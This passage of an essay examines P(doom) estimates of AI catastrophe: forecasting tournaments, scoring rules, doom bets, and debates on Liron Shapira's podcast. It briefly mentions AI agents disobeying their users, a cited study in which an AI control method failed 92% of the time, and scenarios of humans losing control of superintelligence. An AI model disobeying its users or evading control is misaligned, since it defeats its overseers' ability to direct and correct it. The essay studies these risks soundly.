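Shapira then proposed checking calibration only on questions that the market prices above 70% or below 30%. This would catch forecasters who keep their predictions near 50%, but not those who pick easy questions. Masrani had joked about one such question, saying he could predict a rush of flights at Christmas. Accounting for easy questions requires comparing forecasters with a simple rule on the same questions, as the organizers of an earlier tournament have since done.

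### The extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presented the results of a contest that ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. The contest's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

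By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the contest's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and the results on three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected too much, however, from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide.

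Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that predicted current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so Masrani's complaint about easy questions has some merit. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

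Short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk, so copying the best forecasters would not help someone settle on a P(doom). The AI questions give a reason to prefer the experts to the superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but all four results concern what AI can do, not whether people will lose control of it.

A later Forecasting Research Institute study examined that disagreement with 22 participants. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. This approach is sensible, although Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

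Forecasters do change their minds about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them.

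The newest risk estimates are for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey conducted in May and June. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. With rapid progress, the median for 2050 was 5%. Shapira said in 2025 that his P(doom) would be about 75% if he knew superhuman AI was coming. His definition of doom is different, but not by enough to explain that gap. He and the typical expert disagree mainly about what happens after such AI exists, and none of the 38 settled questions tested that.

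### How long a record would be enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an enormous track record couldn't show who is right about small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering two different sets of questions. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

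F is the better forecaster, but under the Brier score each of them would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would have to make about a hundred million.

This is because F and G differ on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those. G's Brier score is worse by an average of about 0.00003 on those questions, or 0.0000003 when spread over all questions. Scores on single questions vary by about 0.3, depending on luck and difficulty. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes a trillion forecasts to make it a million times smaller, about the size of the difference between F and G.

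These huge numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical 99% of the time and most of the noise would cancel. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either score. Looking only at events to which G gave a 1% chance, someone could learn something from about a thousand forecasts, since about five of the events would have happened instead of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable". But there aren't a thousand possible extinctions to check, and a thousand ordinary unlikely events would be good evidence about AI only if skill at forecasting them carries over to forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens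 would land within a year.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of rare dangers upward. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure. But the average is also the correct number for an expected-value calculation, so reporting it is not obviously a mistake.

The thought experiment is relevant to a choice between 3% and 0.38%, or between 1% and 0.01%, but has little to do with 50%. A forecaster who gave 50% to ten unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1%, would most likely see none of them happen. If 50% had been right, the chance of that would have been 1 in 1,024, so a habit of overestimating on that scale would soon show up. Shapira has made only one forecast of doom, so the experiment neither discredits nor supports his number.

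### Betting on the end of the world

A market price for doom would be useful even without a long record, but no market can produce a meaningful price. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if AI destroys humanity. Even a buyer who is 90% sure of doom has no use for it, because after doom there will be nobody to pay out and nothing to buy, so the contract is worth about zero to optimists and pessimists alike. Masrani suggested that the holder could sell it early as other people grew more afraid. Shapira replied that the next buyer would have the same problem and would have to find another buyer, as in a Ponzi scheme.

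Masrani believed that some market put the probability of apocalypse at around 3 to 5%, and he accused Shapira of trusting markets only when their estimates matched his own. Shapira has a sound reason to ignore such a price, but that reason also weakens his argument. If markets can't forecast doom, their good calibration on other questions isn't evidence that anybody's forecast of doom is reliable.

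The alternative is for the person who doubts doom to pay first, as in the loan Shapira proposed to his guests. At 5% interest, their $1,000 would grow to about $2,650 over twenty years. If Shapira sees only a 50% chance that he will have to repay, he can promise twice as much, about $5,300, and break even by his own estimate. A lender who puts doom at 1% needs only about $2,680 to break even. Both would expect to gain from any repayment between those two figures.

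Agreeing to such a loan is weaker evidence of someone's P(doom) than it seems. Repaying $5,300 on $1,000 after twenty years amounts to interest of about 8.7% a year, a rate many people would accept without thinking about doom at all. If Shapira would normally pay 8% for a loan, agreeing to these terms would imply a P(doom) of only about 12%.

The lender also has to consider the risk that Shapira dies, goes bankrupt or refuses to pay. A lender who is sure the world will survive but sees a 50% chance of default would demand the same $5,300. If a guest turns the offer down, you can't tell whether the guest fears AI or doubts Shapira. Collateral held by a third party would help, but then Shapira couldn't spend that money before the world ends, which is his reason for borrowing.

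### Shapira's own forecasts

In 2023 Shapira predicted that chatbots would push US unemployment up by at least two percentage points by the middle of 2025, from about 4% to 6%, but it stayed at about 4%. He brought up this miss himself on a podcast in 2025, then joked that he would "double down" and extend the deadline by two years. As he described it, the forecast had no probability, so it can't be scored. The Brier penalty for a miss depends on the forecaster's confidence, and is 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%.

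Shapira has also lost money betting on his views about AI. In *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* (May 2026), he described losing about $10,000, half on Amazon and half on Google, on short-dated call options, which pay off only if a share price rises above a set level before a set date. He was betting that AI companies would prosper, as he expects them to until shortly before disaster. He said that similar bets had made money in earlier weeks, and he also takes credit for having called the peak of the cryptocurrency bubble. A handful of hits and misses chosen by the forecaster is far too little to establish anyone's calibration, so it gives no reason to trust Shapira's number over the tournament medians.

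Shapira told Jaffee in 2023 that he would lower his estimate by "a few percent" because of the superforecasters. He would drop from 50% to 47%, for example, if he gave their median of 0.38% a weight of about 6% and his own view the other 94%. He argued that they had made their forecasts before ChatGPT and relied too much on past frequencies. Their later misses on AI progress support this criticism to some extent, but don't show whether his reasons for expecting doom are sound.

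In the same interview, he said slow progress toward superintelligence was the evidence that would most easily lower his number. Progress has not been slow. Besides the Olympiad result, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, which Shapira discussed on the same livestream as his losses. By his 2023 test, then, he had no reason to lower his P(doom) and might have had a reason to raise it.

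If nearly all of Shapira's doom scenarios require superhuman AI, his 75% chance of doom given such AI and his total of 50% imply that he thought it had about a two-thirds chance of arriving in time (0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50). If three years of fast progress then raised that chance to 90%, his P(doom) should have risen to about 68%. To stay at 50%, he would have had to lower the 75% to about 56%, perhaps because AI had behaved better than he feared. Instead, he kept the total at 50% and changed its date from 2040 to 2050.

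Shapira told Jaffee that he should lower his estimate a little each time AI does something new without running out of control. But he attributed the good behavior of current models mostly to their lack of power, and said in 2025 that even a decade of stalled progress would change only his timeline, not his expectation of doom once superhuman AI arrives. To change that expectation, he would need to see AI steer events better than the best humans, with no sign of doom following.

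## What does asking every guest for a number achieve?

On *Doom Debates*, Shapira asks his guests for their P(Doom) after a sung jingle ("P(Doom), P(Doom), what's your P(Doom)?"). He has made the question a recurring segment and the show's tagline. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode published on November 21, 2025, Tegmark, an MIT professor who studies AI, said over 90%. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said about 0.01%.

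Some guests refuse to answer, as Masrani and Chugg did in 2024, and others answer only in part. In early 2026 the economist Noah Smith put the chance of human extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10%. When Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse that humanity never recovers from, Smith said he had no useful number.

Smith was also a rare guest whose number had changed, as Shapira announced in the title *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* Smith now said 10%. Two months earlier he had said 0.1% for extinction alone, and he thought he might have said 1% for a collapse of civilization, so tenfold is a fair comparison. Shapira established what had changed in about six minutes. Smith still thought it very unlikely that a superintelligent AI would decide to kill everyone, but he now worried about a person telling AI agents to design and release a deadly virus. News of AI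 agents disobeying their users therefore lowers his P(doom), though it would raise the estimates of many people who also say 10%.

### One bit of information

Shapira defended the question on LessWrong, in reply to a former guest who had called P(doom) a dumb meme. He conceded that debating whether the risk is 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if nearly everyone put it between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests, he wrote, either dispute the whole idea of such a probability or give a figure like 0.1%, which he finds crazy. The answer may therefore carry only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no, but he thinks it is the most important bit because guests' policy views often follow from it.

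"About one bit" is a good estimate. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside or outside it gives 0.92 bits on average. This figure measures how hard the answer is to predict, not how much it matters.

Another problem is that sorting guests by whether their number falls within 10–90%, as Shapira describes, would put Tegmark and Ball in the same group, since both are outside that range. A single cut at 10% would work better, with Tegmark and Shapira on one side and Ball on the other.

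### Does the number explain the policy?

The Tegmark and Ball debate is Shapira's main example of policy views following from a number. Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Ball opposed the ban. After an hour, Shapira suggested that the two might be closer on policy than they sounded, and that they really disagreed about what would happen without new rules. He then asked for their numbers.

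Ball and Tegmark answered slightly different questions. Ball's 0.01% was for AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people. Tegmark's figure was for humans losing control of superintelligence if AI companies never faced anything like the approval process for new drugs. He cited a paper he had written with three MIT students, in which a popular method of control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. People could lose control of AI without dying, so the different definitions explain some of the gap, but they can hardly account for a factor of 9,000.

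Part of Ball's case depends on his probability of doom. He accepted that lawsuits are no use after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that such risks are a classic reason for making rules in advance. He opposed licensing because he had seen no evidence that the danger justified its drawbacks, a position nobody who put the danger at 90% could hold.

Ball's other reasons would still apply at a much higher P(doom). He feared that unions and established businesses would use a licensing body to block AI that threatened jobs, that a ban would leave the research to a monopoly, and that licensing would make tyranny more likely. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Ball, says that Ball expects some form of superintelligence within 20 years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. Ball nevertheless believes that a democratic government should mostly react to events,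 and this belief doesn't come from any forecast about AI.

An expected-value calculation shows how P(doom) and the other reasons together determine whether a policy is worthwhile. Suppose licensing would halve the risk of doom but add one percentage point to the risk of permanent tyranny, and tyranny is half as bad as doom. Licensing is then worthwhile if P(doom) is above 1%, so Tegmark should support it and Ball should oppose it, even if they agree about the side effects. If licensing instead added twenty points to the risk of tyranny, the break-even point would be 20%, and two people with P(doom) estimates of 12% and 50%, both within Shapira's range, would disagree about whether to support it.

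The gap between Tegmark's and Ball's probabilities of doom is large enough to explain their disagreement about policy. But their policy views may also have shaped their estimates, since someone who distrusts regulators may be quicker to dismiss a danger that calls for regulation. It would help to ask Ball what policies he would support if he came to believe the risk was 10%.

Shapira has also accepted that the number often makes no difference to policy. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a mid-2025 debate, Liam Robins listed policies that he thought made sense at almost any P(doom), including public funding for safety research and better cybersecurity at AI companies. Shapira agreed that there were many such policies.

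### What a single number leaves out

The LessWrong critic had met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand humans alive, and who therefore put their P(doom) at about zero. People also assume different deadlines, from five years to the end of the century. Defenders of the question reply that "I'm worried about AI" is just as vague. It is, but its vagueness is obvious, while "40%" sounds like the answer to a precise question.

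Naming an outcome and a date would solve most of this. Shapira tried this with Ball, offering "a catastrophe of extinction scale" that might leave half of humanity alive but living like cavemen. Tegmark asked whether a permanent dictatorship like the one in *1984* would also count, but nobody answered him.

#### Forecasts about things people can change

The critic's next objection was that a forecast can sound like resignation. If a man tells his wife they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she may doubt his commitment and raise her own estimate to 14%, which makes him raise his. A low number can also mislead. Some people have a low P(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, but a listener may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary.

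One reply is that almost nobody can change the odds of doom by more than a tiny amount, so most people can forecast it as they would the weather. This is true of a typical podcast guest but not of the head of an AI company or a government. When such leaders predict that their rivals will never slow down, they also signal that they won't slow down themselves.

Guests would do better to give separate numbers for separate policies. Tegmark's figure of over 90% assumed no regulation, and he described himself as "quite optimistic" because he didn't think China would allow a race to build something nobody could control. If, for example, he thought there was an 80% chance of regulation that cut the risk to 10%, his overall P(doom) would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%.

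"No regulation" is still hard to define. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that companies work on controlling their AI anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Nobody can easily say what would happen without any safety work. Ball expected the companies to be cautious, since he thought none of them would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, hadn't known what it would do either.

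#### Counting the same opinion twice

People who hear each other's numbers may also count the same evidence twice. The critic imagines asking people to guess the number of beans in a jar. The first writes 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000 but sees the first guess and writes 3,000. That may be a sensible correction, but averaging the written guesses now gives 2,000, while averaging the independent guesses would have given 3,000.

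The critic would rather hear what changed someone's mind, and by how much. A pessimist might start at odds of 99 to 1 in favor of doom and drop to 9 to 1 after learning of a promising safety technique. The pessimist would still sound hopeless, but the technique would have cut the odds by a factor of 11, which is useful to know for people who don't share the pessimism.

#### A badge of membership

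Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Shapira adds to the pressure to give a high number by calling 10–90% the "sane zone" and saying he strongly suspects that anyone at 4% is "being dumb". A reader on LessWrong pointed out to him that sanity depends on how someone arrives at a belief, which a number doesn't show.

Still, the question can get people to say things they otherwise wouldn't. Another LessWrong reader described AI safety researchers who seem cheerful but privately think everyone will probably die. When asked how serious the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might about climate change, and their real view becomes clear only when they give a number.

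Even then, people interpret the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose P(doom) was about a thousandth of hers, or 0.015%, which is close to Ball's. Shapira's one-bit classification would put Khan on the same side as him.

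### Asking for a policy or a reason

Even Yudkowsky wishes people would stop exchanging these numbers. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares a P(doom) to an astrological sign. He says that any useful figure would depend on what people do, and that two people with the same figure may have wildly different ideas about AI. He also says that most people lack the calibration training needed to give a meaningful number, and that turning an intuition into a number may distort the intuition. He would rather ask for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

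His question suits the Tegmark and Ball debate well, though their numbers only showed how far apart they were. They found common ground by talking about policy. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light rule requiring a company to make a good quantitative case that its AI won't overthrow the government. Ball said he might support asking AI companies for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

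But readers of the thread found his question hard to answer. It leaves open whether the policy is for a company, a country or the whole world. No policy can rule out extinction completely, so somebody also has to decide whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10% or to 1%. That figure is also a P(doom), for a particular policy. An interviewer could ask both how likely doom is if nothing changes and what would bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

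Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They consider this especially important when a policy mainly burdens certain people, as restrictions on releasing AI models openly do. By this standard, even a correct figure from Shapira's segment could not justify a law, though the reasons guests give in the rest of the interview might.

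Tegmark would make the companies explain the risk. He said that anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States must first show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and he wants something similar for AI. This would address the complaint that governments would be acting on guesses, but it would amount to a ban until someone works out how to do the calculation.

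### How Liam Robins got from 3% to 8%

Robins was a mathematics student at George Washington University when he went on the show. He had worked out his P(doom) with Shapira's "Doom Train", a list of eleven claims that might give someone a reason not to expect doom, such as that highly intelligent AI will turn out to be moral. This gave him 37.5%. He then multiplied by three discounts for things he thought the list left out:

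0.375 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 3.4%

Shapira challenged all three:

- The 0.75 was for past predictions of doom that had failed. Shapira answered that people would see a record without extinctions whether or not doom was near, because nobody is around to look back on their own extinction. Robins raised the factor to 0.8.
- The 0.2 was for the superforecasters' low estimates. Shapira mentioned a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, that had put the chance of AI catastrophe at 32%, and repeated his point that many low forecasts dated from before ChatGPT. Robins doubled the factor to 0.4.
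- The 0.6 was for AI developers and senior officials, who seemed calm. Shapira read out warnings from former national security officials who had endorsed a book on AI doom. Robins raised the factor to 0.7.

Multiplying the new factors gave 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 8%. Robins's odds rose from about 1:32 to about 1:11.5, a 2.8-fold increase. Shapira compared this to a jump from 50% to more than 90%, but a 2.8-fold increase in the odds would raise 50% only to 74%.

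Most of the change came from the superforecasters' discount, and Shapira's point about ChatGPT was a weak reason to change it. Robins had relied on the 0.12% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptical group, made in April and May 2023, several months after ChatGPT's release. A better objection is that the organizers had selected that group for its skepticism. Robins also called his discounts Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, not the probability. Calculated that way, his P(doom) would have been about 5% before the debate and 12% after. His gut feeling at the end was still 5%.

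By 2026 Robins had decided that the discounts were a mistake, and he published a new figure of 17.42%. His estimate from the list had risen to 42.22%, mainly because AI had progressed quickly and had not become more moral as it became more capable. He dropped the discount for failed prophecies because most of them came from cranks and zealots, whereas leading AI researchers were warning about their own field. He dropped the one for calm insiders because they were no longer calm: more than a thousand AI company employees had called on the US government to help slow the technology down. He still trusted the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and gave them 60% of the weight:

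0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

The discounts he had settled on in the debate would have reduced 42.22% to only 9.5%, so most of the increase came from the new method. Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given about 9%, and 40% about 26%, so the decimals in 17.42% are meaningless.

The case also shows how easily people can count an opinion twice. Someone who averages Robins's 17.42% with the superforecasters' 0.88% gets about 9%, but his figure already includes their estimate. Averaging their estimate with his own 42.22% gives about 22%.

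Robins's 3% was outside Shapira's sane zone, but his 37.5% was well inside it. The two men mostly agreed about AI but disagreed about how much to trust other people's opinions of it. Shapira learned this by asking how Robins had reached his number, so it is worth asking guests for a number and then asking how they reached it.

One such case can't show that debate makes people's estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer. It is also weak evidence about other guests. Robins was unusually willing to change his mind, and shortly before the debate an Anthropic paper had led him to lower his probability of AI being aligned by default from 40% to 15%. Shapira says "I never changed the guest's mind", apart from one who went up by five points, evidently Robins. He thinks the debates are worthwhile anyway because they show where people disagree. They may also change viewers' minds,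 which he could test by asking viewers for their P(doom) before and after an episode.
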